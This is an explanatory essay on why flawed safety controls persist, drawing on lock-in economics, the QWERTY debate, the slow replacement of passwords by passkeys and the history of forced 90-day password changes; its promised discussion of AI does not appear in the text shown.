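# Why known-inadequate safety controls persist for decades, and what that predicts for AI

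## What makes an inadequate safety control last

A safety control is any rule, device, test or procedure meant to prevent or limit harm. Some controls stay in use for decades after specialists have published their flaws and agreed on something better. Examples include the password, the magnetic stripe on bank cards and the telephone network that accepts other networks' messages as genuine. Economists have studied this persistence since the 1980s, mostly in ordinary technologies such as keyboards and railways, and security researchers later borrowed their ideas. Persistence is now a question for artificial intelligence too, where most safety conventions are only a few years old. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) says that scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe neglect social mechanisms, including the way past choices constrain present ones.

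An inadequate control can last when the organisation that runs it does not bear the losses, as happened with cash machines. When a customer of an American bank disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson linked these rules to the pattern of fraud in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). American banks bore the losses from weak protection, so they had a reason to drop controls that failed. Banks in the three European countries could pass the losses to customers, and they grew careless until epidemics of fraud forced them to improve. American banks suffered much less fraud and spent less on security.

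A control is *known-inadequate* if specialists have published and accepted findings that it fails at its stated purpose, a better alternative is available, and the control still dominates in practice. The *lag* is the number of years between the flaw's publication and the point when the control stops dominating. Both dates are slightly imprecise, since specialists may accept the flaw some time after it is published and dominance usually fades over years. For a control that still dominates, the lag so far is only a minimum.

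People may keep a poor control because they are stuck with it or because replacing it isn't worthwhile. These cases look much alike from outside, so a long delay in replacing it doesn't by itself prove that keeping it was a mistake.

### How a practice locks in

*Lock-in* means that a practice stays dominant because of its history, even though many users would choose differently if they were starting afresh. In the best-known account, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the Stanford economic historian Paul David asked why English-language keyboards have the letters QWERTY in the top row.

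Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars carrying the letters, called typebars, tended to clash and jam, and because they struck the paper out of sight, the typist discovered the damage only later. Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the clashes, and mechanics at Remington, the arms maker that took on manufacture in 1873, more or less finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s the United States can't have had many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs without typebars were about to remove the mechanical reason for the layout. Some rivals had the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, which can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typebar-free machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

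David's explanation depends on touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers developed on Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. The first of his three conditions is technical interrelatedness, meaning that a typewriter is worth little to an office without a typist who knows its layout. The second is economies of scale, since every new QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine a better purchase, and every such machine made QWERTY a better skill to learn. The third is that the investment was nearly irreversible, because typists are expensive to retrain. Few employers would pay for retraining, because the typist could take the skill to another firm. Since keyboards were cheaper to change than typists' habits, manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

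W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models this kind of process mathematically. Douglas Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* illustrates the model with small numbers. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order and make one permanent choice. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for later adopters.

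Suppose *a* people have already adopted A and *b* people have adopted B. A newcomer who prefers B values A at 8 + 0.1*a* and B at 10 + 0.1*b*, and so takes A once *a* − *b* is greater than 20. Until then, all adopters follow their own taste, so A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running score of coin tosses. Once A is more than 20 ahead, everyone takes it and its lead can only grow. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than 20 ahead. The lead is certain to cross one of these limits eventually, after about 440 adopters on average. Each technology wins half the time, and knowing everyone's preferences would not help an observer predict which will win.

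Outside pressure also becomes less effective as A's lead grows. When A is 30 ahead, a newcomer who prefers B is better off with A by only 1, so a subsidy of 2 for B would change that person's choice. When A is 100 ahead, the gap is 8, and the same subsidy would not be enough. Using an earlier version of the model, Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, warned that policy has little margin for error, because a small subsidy fails to revive the excluded technology and a large one drives out the dominant technology.

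Neither technology is better for everybody in this version. Arthur's worry about quality comes from a variant in which all adopters have the same tastes. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 0.1 with each adoption, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 0.3. The first adopter chooses A, which raises A's payoff for the second, so everyone after that chooses A too. After 90 adoptions of A, the next adopter gets 19, but would have gotten 31 if the first 90 had chosen B. Each adopter still made the best choice available at the time. Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with showing that the old economic rule that markets choose the best technology holds only under certain conditions.

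The result depends on the assumptions that adopters look only at past adoptions, that nobody owns or promotes B, and that the gains from adoption keep accumulating. Arthur noted that if the gains level off, both technologies can survive.

### When keeping the old practice is no mistake

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the keyboard story first. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s on a rival layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. By the Navy's figures, retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse.

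*Typing Errors* (1996), an article in the magazine Reason, told the story of the Navy report for a general audience. Several major libraries could not produce a copy of the report, and one eventually came from a Vermont organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts. In the experiment, 14 typists retrained on the Dvorak layout went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours. Another 18, who started at 29 words a minute, improved by 28 per cent after retraining on QWERTY. But the experimenters scored the two groups differently, comparing the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the layout, was the Navy's top expert on time-and-motion studies and, by one later account,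 ran the experiment himself.

Part of David's case survives this. Puffert reports estimates of Dvorak's real advantage that range from 2 per cent to about 10 per cent, and points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument about who taught typing, and on which machines. So historical events may well have determined which keyboard became standard. Puffert agrees with the critics that switching now would not pay. The argument continues in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025), which lists the inefficiency of QWERTY among the misconceptions that David's article spread.

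For safety controls, the episode is mostly relevant to the second test, which concerns a better alternative. Evidence that an alternative is better often comes from the people who invented or sell it, and for decades nobody seems to have checked the Navy study.

The more general objection came in 1995, when Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separated three things that the literature had run together. *Path dependence* means that outcomes depend on the route by which people reached them, and it comes in degrees. They illustrate the degrees with imagined versions of the contest between the VHS and Beta videotape formats:

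- In first-degree path dependence an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Two formats are equally good, and one wins by luck.
- In second-degree path dependence the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. Buyers settle on VHS, and Beta later proves the better format. People may regret the outcome, though they made no avoidable error.
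- Third-degree path dependence requires a better arrangement that people knew of and could have reached at a cost smaller than the gain, and did not reach. Most buyers prefer Beta, say, but each is unaware that the others do too.

A claim of harmful lock-in has to meet the third-degree standard, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that much lock-in does. In Arthur's variant, somebody who knew that B would one day be worth 31 could buy the rights to it, pay the early adopters to take it, and recover the money later. Lock-in of this kind lasts only if someone knows that B is better and nobody finds a way to profit from knowing it, conditions that they call very restrictive.

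Under this scheme, users of a control can plead ignorance of its flaw until specialists publish it, and the worst one can say is that they were unlucky. After publication, their only remaining defence is the cost of switching. A critic who shows that a control meets the three tests for known inadequacy has therefore established most of a third-degree claim, but must still show that the total benefits of switching, for everyone affected, exceed the total costs.

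British railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. According to research by the historian Peter Scott, summarised by Puffert, larger modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and given society as a whole a return of about 24 per cent. The railways did not switch because collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, the savings would have been small until most of the fleet was new, and regulation required the railways either to carry the old wagons at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. After the Second World War the state nationalised both the railways and the mines, and the old wagons soon went out of use.

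Puffert leaves open whether that was third-degree path dependence, because Scott never estimated what it would have cost to change the ownership rules earlier. A strict reader of Liebowitz and Margolis could argue that keeping the wagons was efficient because the obstacles were costs like any others, but if every obstacle to a change counts as a cost of it, whatever persists is efficient by definition and the test can never identify an inefficiency. It is more useful to ask who bears each cost and where it comes from. New wagons use up steel and labour whoever owns them, whereas compensating the owners of old ones mostly moves money from one party to another, and the amount depended on a rule that Parliament could rewrite.

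Experimental evidence also supports the sceptics. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran laboratory markets in 2009 to see whether participants would stay with an inferior product, and found no case in which they did, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). This weakens strong claims about lock-in in consumer markets. It applies less to safety, where regulators, standards bodies and auditors make many of the choices, and where no entrepreneur can buy up a rule and sell a better one. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), who are among the sceptics, found no empirical support for inferior lock-in in private markets, but added, "In nonmarket contexts less is known."

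### Six forces that hold a control in place

Six forces can stretch a lag, and known-inadequate controls differ in how many of them apply.

A *network effect* is the gain each user gets from others using the same thing. Anyone who switches alone loses that gain, and this effect drives the outcome in Arthur's model. Puffert gives a farming example that is closer to safety, drawn from work by Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby. A farmer can control pests partly with predatory insects instead of chemicals, but pesticide drifting from neighbouring fields often makes this impossible. The method works only if the whole district adopts it, and persuading everyone is often too expensive.

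*Switching costs* are the money, labour and disruption needed to replace a practice already in use. Spain's railways still run on a different gauge from France's because converting them would cost an estimated 5 billion dollars. Of the six forces, switching costs most often make it sensible for everybody to keep the old practice. But Anderson describes vendors who deliberately raise these costs by making their systems incompatible and hard to reverse-engineer.

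An *externality* arises when someone other than the party who decides bears the loss from a failure. This is Anderson's central point about security, and the European cash machines were an example. He gives another from the economist Hal Varian, in which computer owners might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machines but would hardly spend $1 to stop intruders from using those machines to attack Amazon. A better product would not have helped much, because the attacks did not lose money for the people who needed to buy it. Varian's remedy was to make the operators of the networks that the attack traffic comes from pay for the damage, since they can put pressure on their own users.

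Some changes need the agreement of many parties. A *veto player* is a party that can stop a change by refusing it. If ten parties must all agree, and each independently agrees with a probability of 90 per cent, the change goes through only about 35 per cent of the time. Ownership of the British coal wagons was divided among many parties in roughly this way. A *gatekeeper*, by contrast, can impose a change on many others, as the state could once it owned both the railways and the mines.

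*Codification* means writing a practice into a law, standard, contract or audit, so that dropping it counts as a breach. The wagon rules made sense in the mid-nineteenth century, when they protected wagon owners from opportunism by the railways, but by the early twentieth century they penalised any railway that tried to modernise. Codification also shifts blame, because a manager can defend keeping a bad but required control by pointing to the rules, but has to answer for whatever happens after dropping it. Official approval does not guarantee quality either. Anderson and Tyler Moore, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), remark that some evaluation schemes are so badly run that approved products are less secure than random ones.

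Feedback is *weak* when nobody can observe whether a control prevents harm, so its results don't lead anyone to correct it. A year without a break-in may mean that the lock works or that no burglar came. Anderson connects the problem to the economics of used cars. If a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers can tell them apart, buyers will offer at most the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market. The market for security products can decline in the same way when buyers can't see their quality. Anderson and Moore conclude that people cannot manage these risks better until they can measure them better. The security researcher Cormac Herley goes further, arguing that no observation could refute the claim that a given security measure is necessary.

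## Passwords as the way to log in

Computer passwords date from the early 1960s, when time-sharing systems such as MIT's let many people use one machine at once and each needed a way to keep files private. In 1979 Robert Morris and Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories published a study of passwords that real users had chosen. They guessed more than three quarters of them. Later researchers have repeated the exercise with dictionary attacks, which try likely words one after another, and have gotten into a substantial share of accounts every time.

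The lag for passwords starts in 1979, and alternatives soon followed. Leslie Lamport described a system of one-time codes in 1981, and companies have sold code-generating tokens for decades. Bill Gates declared the password dead in a 2004 speech. In 2009 Cormac Herley, Paul van Oorschot and Andrew Patrick asked whether passwords would still be everywhere in 2019, and they were. In *A Research Agenda Acknowledging the Persistence of Passwords* (2012), Herley and van Oorschot noted that more than seven years after Gates's speech, some individual websites had hundreds of millions of password-protected accounts.

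### Twenty-five benefits

In the same year, Herley and van Oorschot worked with Joseph Bonneau and Frank Stajano of Cambridge to find out what the proposed replacements lacked. Their paper, *The Quest to Replace Passwords*, listed 25 benefits that an ideal login method would offer and rated passwords and 35 replacements on each. The replacements included password managers, fingerprints, printed sheets of codes, picture-based passwords and services that let people log in to one site with an account from another.

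Eight of the benefits concern usability and six concern deployability, meaning how cheaply and easily people and websites can adopt the method. The other eleven concern security, including privacy. A method can offer a benefit, almost offer it, or not offer it. For example, a method that needs a mobile phone almost offers the benefit of having nothing to carry, because people carry their phones anyway. A method resists limited guessing if, for example, an attacker with ten guesses per account per day could break into at most 1 per cent of accounts in a year. The team assumed that websites store passwords properly, which many don't, and that users keep choosing weak passwords and reusing them.

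Nearly all the replacements did better than passwords on some benefits, but none kept every benefit that passwords provide.

The RSA SecurID token, long the market leader among hardware tokens, is a good example. It is a small device with a display and a secret number, called a seed, stored inside. Every 60 seconds it computes a new six-digit code from the seed. RSA's customer, usually an employer or a bank, runs a server that can compute the same code. To log in, the user types a four-digit PIN followed by the code on the display. These are the ratings that Bonneau and colleagues gave to passwords and to the token:

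| Group | Benefit | Password | SecurID token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | Nothing to remember | no | no |
| Usability | No added burden as accounts multiply | no | no |
| Usability | Nothing to carry | yes | no |
| Usability | No physical effort beyond pressing a button | no | no |
| Usability | Easy to learn | yes | yes |
| Usability | Quick to use | yes | almost |
| Usability | Few errors | almost | almost |
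| Usability | Easy recovery after loss | yes | no |
| Deployability | Open to disabled people who can use passwords | yes | no |
| Deployability | Negligible cost per user | yes | no |
| Deployability | Works with a site's existing login system | yes | no |
| Deployability | Works in an ordinary browser | yes | yes |
| Deployability | Mature | yes | yes |
| Deployability | Free of royalties and trade secrets | yes | no |
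| Security | Resists someone watching the login | no | yes |
| Security | Resists guesses based on personal details | almost | yes |
| Security | Resists limited guessing | no | yes |
| Security | Resists unlimited guessing | no | yes |
| Security | Resists malware and eavesdropping | no | yes |
| Security | Resists leaks from other sites | no | yes |
| Security | Resists phishing | no | yes |
| Security | Resists theft of a device | yes | yes |
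| Security | No third party to trust | yes | no |
| Security | Needs the user's explicit consent | yes | yes |
| Security | Sites cannot link a user's accounts | yes | yes |

The token does better than the password on seven benefits, all in security, worse on eight, and the same on ten. Replacing a lost token takes longer than resetting a forgotten password through an emailed link. Blind users can't read the display. A person with accounts at 25 sites, which was the average in one study of browser users, would need 25 tokens. The token also depends on RSA, which kept a copy of every seed. In March 2011 attackers broke into RSA's database, and until the company replaced a token, only the four-digit PIN protected the account.

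The SecurID token's rating for resisting phishing, in which a fake login page collects what the user types, is generous. The definition requires only that a stolen code be useless later, and a SecurID code is useless an hour after it is collected. Bonneau and colleagues deliberately excluded relay attacks, in which the attacker passes the code to the real site within a minute and can still get in.

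Whether the token is better overall depends on how much each benefit matters. The paper gives a formula for a single score, *S* = Σ *W*·*b*, where *b* is the rating on a benefit, from 0 to 1, and *W* is that benefit's weight. If "almost" counts as a half and all weights are 1, the password scores 15 and the token 14. If the security benefits count double, the token scores 24 and the password 19.5. Bonneau and colleagues refused to supply weights and warned against ranking methods by counting benefits, since a bank and a gaming site would reasonably weight them differently. The token's extra security may well be worth the cost and trouble for a bank account, but the argument is much weaker for an account on a newspaper's website.

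Passwords had an advantage in this comparison, by the paper's own account. Four of the six deployability benefits use passwords as the standard, and any method that has been around for decades would tend to have the other two. A replacement that requires websites to change their login systems therefore loses a mark however good it is. That makes sense for measuring how hard it would be to switch, but a test for lock-in should not count compatibility with existing systems. Without that criterion, the token would still rate worse than passwords on cost, recovery and the need to carry something. So the ratings don't show that passwords won only because they came first.

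They also make it doubtful that passwords were a known-inadequate control in 2012, at least for ordinary accounts. Specialists had accepted that passwords were flawed, and passwords dominated, but there was no better alternative. Many security experts thought tokens were good enough to justify a switch, but websites that wanted visitors evidently disagreed.

### Why websites stayed with passwords

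Herley and van Oorschot's explanation starts with cost. A new website can give each user a password for practically nothing. Users already understand passwords, can open an account in seconds, and can log in from any browser. If they forget the password, software sends them a reset link without any work by staff. Facebook had almost a million users before it took any outside funding, and a start-up that hopes to grow like that can't afford even a small charge per account. By the time it has plenty of money and hundreds of millions of users, it would have to retrain all of them to replace passwords, and there is seldom a good time to switch in between.

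A site gains nothing by being the first to replace passwords. It would have to deal with confused users and pay for support calls, and it might lose some users to a competitor that still accepted passwords. A site that waits can learn from others' mistakes, so Herley and van Oorschot think being last is often a real advantage. When PayPal and the games company Blizzard offered alternatives to passwords, hardly any users chose them.

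Replacing passwords also requires cooperation among users, websites, browser makers, software companies and governments, which all have a stake in how people log in. In 2012 none of them could impose a solution, though several could block one. OpenID, a system that lets a person log in to one website with an account from another, ran into this problem. Many websites were willing to provide the accounts, since that strengthened their own position, but few would accept accounts from other sites, because that would put another company between them and their customers.

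Nobody knew how much harm passwords did, either. Estimates of annual losses from cybercrime in the two years before the article ranged from $560 million to $1 trillion, and many came from companies that sold security products. In its 2011 strategy for online identity, the US government put the cost of identity theft at $37 billion but did not estimate how much of that was due to passwords. Herley and van Oorschot said that nobody could draw even an approximate pie chart of the accounts attackers take over in a year, divided by methods such as guessing, phishing, and software that records keystrokes. Without that breakdown, buyers can't tell whether a new login method stops the attacks that matter or only the ones its inventor had in mind.

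These causes correspond to three of the six forces: switching costs, veto players and weak feedback. Login devices also faced a network effect, since users and sites each had little reason to adopt them before the other did.

### The case that passwords are the best fit

Herley and van Oorschot argued that passwords are the best fit for many purposes, though not by themselves for those that need the highest security. Passwords protect everything from brokerage accounts to throwaway email addresses and airport wifi, so it is naive to expect one technology to replace them everywhere. Anyone who wants to replace passwords should first identify the accounts where the harm is large enough to justify paying for something better.

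They also questioned whether stolen passwords lead to much loss. To steal from a bank account, a criminal needs the password and a way to get the money out, usually through a "money mule" who receives the stolen funds and passes them on. They cite evidence that criminals break into many more accounts each year than they can empty, because mules are scarce. When 32 million usernames and passwords leaked from the company RockYou, no visible surge in fraud followed, although a link between the two would be hard to prove.

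Large sites also have defences that the user never sees. They can limit login attempts, which makes even a fairly weak password hard to guess. They can track the network addresses that logins come from, and banks check for fraud after the login. The password may therefore be only one of several defences, though researchers tend to treat it as the last. If so, current systems could be protecting money fairly well even while failing to protect passwords. A stronger login might not reduce fraud, because malware on the user's computer can take over the session after the user logs in.

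Herley and van Oorschot argue that companies presumably have estimates of their own losses and, by keeping passwords, show that they prefer those losses to the uncertainties of an alternative. They add that anyone who says the companies are wrong is assuming that researchers understand the business tradeoffs better than businesses do.

This is a strong argument about the company's losses, but users are harmed too. American banks generally refund stolen money, but nobody can refund the time a customer spends dealing with the theft, or the privacy lost when health records leak. A website can ignore harm that falls on its users, as the European banks did with their cash machines. The case that passwords were the best fit was plausible in 2012 but untested. If nobody has measured the harm from passwords, nobody can show whether it is better to keep or replace them.

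### How a passkey works, and what it changes

The main rival to the password is now the *passkey*, which Apple, Google and Microsoft jointly backed in 2022. When a user creates one for a website, their phone or computer generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key, and sends only the public key to the site. At each login, the site sends a fresh random message. The user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN, and the device signs the message with the private key. The site then checks the signature with the public key. Because the site never receives the private key, a thief who breaks into its database can't use what is stored there to log in.

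The key pair also works for only one web domain. The browser passes the device the address of the page requesting the login, and the device offers only the key for that address. If an employee lands on a convincing copy of the company's login page at a slightly different address, the device has no key for it, even if the employee doesn't notice the difference. Pogorelec (2026), in *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*, describes this as moving the check from the reader's eye to the key. Tying the key to the domain also defeats the relay attack that gets past a SecurID code, because the fake site never obtains a signature that the real one would accept.

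Passkeys remove several of the 2012 obstacles. Users don't have to remember anything, and most already own a suitable device, so the cost per user is close to zero and nobody has to carry 25 tokens. Browsers support passkeys without extra software. Passkeys may even give websites a reason to move early, because a shop loses sales when customers can't log in. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025) contains figures from nine large companies, where 93 per cent of passkey logins succeeded, against 63 per cent for other methods. The FIDO Alliance is the industry association that promotes passkeys, and people who set one up may already be better with technology, so the true difference could be smaller. Herley and van Oorschot had predicted that where better security did not pay for itself, passwords would last until somebody found an easier method.

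Websites still have to change their login systems to support passkeys. Most also keep the password as a fallback, so an attacker can ignore the passkey and go after the password.

Account recovery is harder. If the private key exists only on a phone, a user who loses the phone also loses the key. Passkeys can be synchronised through an account with a company such as Apple or Google, but this gives up another of the 2012 benefits, because the user then has to trust that company and needs a safe way to recover that account. A website can instead email a reset link, but then the login is no more secure than the email account, because an attacker who controls that account can get in without the passkey.

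FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) includes a survey of 1,400 decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees. About a third named account recovery as a barrier, yet 89 per cent were confident they could restore access when an employee lost a passkey. Only 38 per cent were very confident. About half of the confident respondents relied on a secure administrative process, which an employer can run because it knows its staff. A free website can't easily do the same for millions of users it doesn't know.

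The harm is also still unmeasured. In a companion survey of 11,000 consumers, 17 per cent knew that someone had broken into at least one of their accounts in the past year, and another 16 per cent had received a notice that their password or data had been exposed. These figures don't measure how much harm the incidents caused.

### Adoption in late 2026

Almost everyone who publishes figures on passkeys has something to sell or promote. Yubico makes hardware security keys, Okta sells login systems to companies, and Dashlane sells a password manager that also stores passkeys. Such firms benefit if passkeys look popular or passwords look dangerously common.

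The best platform figures come from the FIDO Alliance's index of nine companies: Amazon, Google, LY Corporation, Mercari, Microsoft, NTT DOCOMO, PayPal, Target and TikTok. In October 2025, 93 per cent of their accounts could have a passkey, 36 per cent had one, and 26 per cent of logins used one. These companies had been offering passkeys for one to three years, so the average for the whole web is probably lower.

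Dashlane's data are more recent and cover its own customers from July 2025 to June 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*, reports that their passkey logins nearly doubled in a year, to 2.5 million a month. Passkeys made up 28 per cent of logins at Google, 18 per cent at PayPal, 17 per cent at Amazon and 8 per cent at eBay. People who pay for a password manager may care more about security than most, but they also have less reason to give up passwords that their software fills in for them, so these figures could overstate or understate passkey use among the general public.

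The share of logins is a better guide to whether passwords still dominate than FIDO's totals, which make passkeys look much more widely used. The alliance estimates that people use 5 billion passkeys worldwide, and 75 per cent of the consumers in its survey had set up at least one. Someone with one passkey and 80 passwords counts towards that 75 per cent.

Passwords persist at work. In FIDO's survey of organisations, 68 per cent had introduced passkeys for employees or were testing them, but only 30 per cent said staff usually logged in with one. At 57 per cent, staff mostly used a password, either alone or with a code or a prompt on their phone. Organisations that had not yet gone fully passwordless gave three main reasons, tied at 16 per cent each: older systems might not be compatible, recovery was a worry, and passwords with a second check were good enough for now. The last reason is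 the practitioners' version of the best-fit argument.

Even many specialists still use passwords. Yubico and Okta asked 1,890 technology and security professionals in nine countries how they log in to work accounts. Pogorelec reports that the most common answer, at 43 per cent, was a username and password, although 87 per cent of the group knew about passkeys. About half had received a password when they started their current job. According to the survey report, people keep using whatever login method the IT department gives them on their first day. Both vendors have an interest in moving companies away from passwords, but the survey fits the other evidence that people who know about a better method still tend to use the one already set up for them.

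If so, whoever chooses the default has a lot of influence, and in 2012 it was not obvious that anyone had that influence. Microsoft made passkeys the default for new accounts in May 2025, and its passwordless logins rose by 120 per cent, according to Dashlane figures in SC Media's *Passkey use doubles year over year; Google, Amazon lead in authentications*, though the figures omit the starting level. In July 2026, Hale's *Goodbye SMS or phone calls* reported that Microsoft would also make passkeys the default in Entra ID, its login service for organisations. In September, Britain's government began offering passkeys to the more than 23 million users of its GOV.UK One Login service, according to Jadhav's *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login* (2026).

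By the end of 2026 the lag had reached 47 years. For most of that time, ordinary websites had no replacement they could adopt without losing something their users cared about. Passkeys have had broad industry backing for only about four years. Few companies have gone further than making passkeys the default, which leaves the password in place for anyone who prefers it. One exception is LY Corporation, which has told Yahoo Japan users that passkeys will become compulsory in spring 2027.

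## Forced password changes every 90 days

Many organisations make their staff choose a new password every 90 days, even when there is no sign that anyone has stolen the old one. Websites kept passwords partly because replacing them needed cooperation from users, browser makers and other sites. But an administrator can switch off the 90-day rule, known as password expiry, in the settings, and no other company has to agree. Nobody benefits from other organisations having the same rule, so network effects can't explain why it lasted.

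Dropping the rule also saves time. Habib, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2018), in *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies*, cite a survey of 4,573 US Department of Commerce employees, who had an average of nine work passwords each. Based on that survey, an employee on a 90-day schedule spent an estimated 12.4 hours a year changing passwords, or about a day and a half of work. Dropping the rule still takes some software and staff, because the usual advice is to watch for stolen passwords instead.

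### The arithmetic behind the rule

Expiry was meant to replace a password before attackers could guess it, and to shut out attackers who had already learned it. The first purpose made some sense when computers were slow. Habib and colleagues explain that cracking a password could then take several months, so changing it every month seemed a reasonable defence. The practice goes back at least to a 1985 US Defense Department guideline, which *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) cites as an early source.

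Suppose a password consists of six random lowercase letters, which allows about 309 million possibilities, and an attacker tries a different one every second. If the password never changes, the attacker has a 10.1 per cent chance of guessing it within 360 days. If it changes every 90 days, the attacker has a fresh 2.5 per cent chance in each period, and the chance of at least one success in four periods is 1 − (1 − 0.0252)⁴, or 9.7 per cent. The changes seem to cut the risk to a quarter only if one counts a single 90-day period and ignores the other three.

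Sonia Chiasson and Paul van Oorschot published the general result in 2015. An attacker with enough time to try every possible password once has at least about a 63 per cent chance of success, however often the user changes the password. If the user changes it *t* times in that period, the attacker tries 1/*t* of the possibilities before each change and misses each password with probability 1 − 1/*t*. The probability of missing all of them is therefore (1 − 1/*t*)^*t*, which never rises above 1/*e*, or about 0.37. The attacker succeeds 75 per cent of the time with two changes, 65 per cent with ten, and 63.4 per cent with a hundred.

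Without expiry, one full search is certain to succeed. At best, expiry reduces that chance to 63 per cent, and an attacker who keeps guessing soon makes up most of the difference. At *t* = 10, four full searches succeed with probability 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 98.5 per cent. Adding one random lowercase letter to the password would do far more, since the same number of guesses as one full search of the original possibilities would cover only one in 26 of the new ones, or about 4 per cent. These figures assume random passwords. People choose much more predictable ones, which helps the attacker with or without expiry.

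The rule spread with the help of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency whose security guidelines federal agencies must follow and many companies copy. Administrators cited its 2004 guideline on electronic authentication for years as a reason to expire passwords. In 2017 Bill Burr, the guideline's retired lead author, told the Wall Street Journal that he regretted much of his advice. He had found little data on real passwords and had relied heavily on a paper from the mid-1980s.

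### What an old password reveals about the new one

Password expiry is also meant to shut out an intruder who already has the password. It had been standard practice for about 25 years when Zhang and colleagues at the University of North Carolina made what they believed was the first measurement of how well it does this.

Their university required a new password every three months. It had to have at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol, and users could not repeat one from the past year. The researchers obtained 51,141 passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, in the order their owners had used them. The passwords were hashed, or scrambled with a function that cannot be reversed, so the researchers hashed guesses and checked for matches. After months of guessing, they had recovered 31,075 of the passwords.

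They then tested whether an intruder who had an old password could guess a later one. For each account, they took a password they had recovered and made the sort of small changes people make, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2" or "$steve27" into "27$steve". Their main list had 534 such changes, and they applied up to three in a row. They found the later password in 41 per cent of accounts, in under three seconds on average.

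That figure is for an offline attack, in which the intruder can test unlimited guesses against something such as a file that the user encrypted with the new password. In an online attack, the intruder has to use the real login page, which may lock the account after a few failures. Using only the 50 most successful changes, applied one at a time, the team found the new password in 17 per cent of accounts, taking fewer than five guesses on average. With a limit of five guesses, it found the password in 13 per cent.

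Strong passwords did not reliably protect accounts. When the researchers sorted the accounts into fifths by estimated password strength, they broke 54 per cent of the weakest fifth and 22 per cent of the next, but between 40 and 44 per cent of each of the three strongest. They suggest that people who have worked to create one good password may be reluctant to create another.

The sample was biased towards accounts that were easy to break. The attack starts from an old password, so the team could test it only on the 7,752 accounts for which they had recovered a suitable one. The owners of the other 2,622 had presumably chosen harder passwords, and may also have changed them less predictably. The team had also used the same small changes to recover some of the passwords, which biases the sample further. If none of the excluded accounts could have been broken, the offline rate would fall from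 41 per cent to about 31 per cent of all accounts. However, the list of changes was far from complete, and a longer one would have broken more accounts.

Expiry did have some effect in the same data, since an intruder with five online guesses failed to get back into 87 per cent of the accounts. But this helps only if the intruder still needs the password when it expires. Under a 90-day rule, a password stolen on a random day stays valid for another 45 days on average. Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies*, cite a study by the security company Agari in which attackers used half of the stolen logins within 12 hours. They add that intruders who want to stay will try to set up other ways in.

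Critics of expiry often also claim that tired users choose weaker passwords. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test this, because they had no comparable accounts without expiry. Habib and colleagues looked for the effect in two online surveys of American workers, with 356 and 339 usable responses, and did not find it. In the first survey, 67 per cent of respondents had made their latest password by modifying the previous one, and 66 per cent thought the new one was about as strong as the old. People whose passwords expired more often did not report reusing passwords more or getting locked out more. These results are self-reported, and many respondents may not know how guessable their passwords are. Still, the case against expiry is stronger if it relies on the small benefit and the wasted time, without the claim that passwords get worse.

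Most people who had to follow the rule believed in it. In the first survey, 82 per cent agreed that frequent expiry made a break-in less likely. Only 10 of the 260 respondents whose passwords expired thought passwords should never expire, and people tended to recommend their own employer's interval. Habib and colleagues conclude that users come to accept security advice they hear often enough from a source they trust, even if there is little evidence for it. Employees who believe in a rule are unlikely to press for its removal, even if it annoys them.

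### The authorities change their advice

Some specialists had questioned expiry by 2006, and the North Carolina study gave them data in 2010. Official advice began to change in 2016. That March, Lorrie Cranor, later one of Habib's co-authors, used the US Federal Trade Commission's website to call for a rethink of mandatory changes. The British government's security advisers published a similar warning that year, and NIST removed regular changes from its draft guidelines. NIST published the final version in June 2017, advising that organisations "should not" require regular changes without a reason such as a stolen password. In 2019 Microsoft dropped expiry from its recommended security settings for Windows 10. A TechCrunch columnist welcomed the decision as a victory for sanity, according to Slashdot's *Should Companies Abandon Their Password Expiration Policies?*. Germany's Federal Office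 for Information Security, the BSI, followed at the start of 2020.

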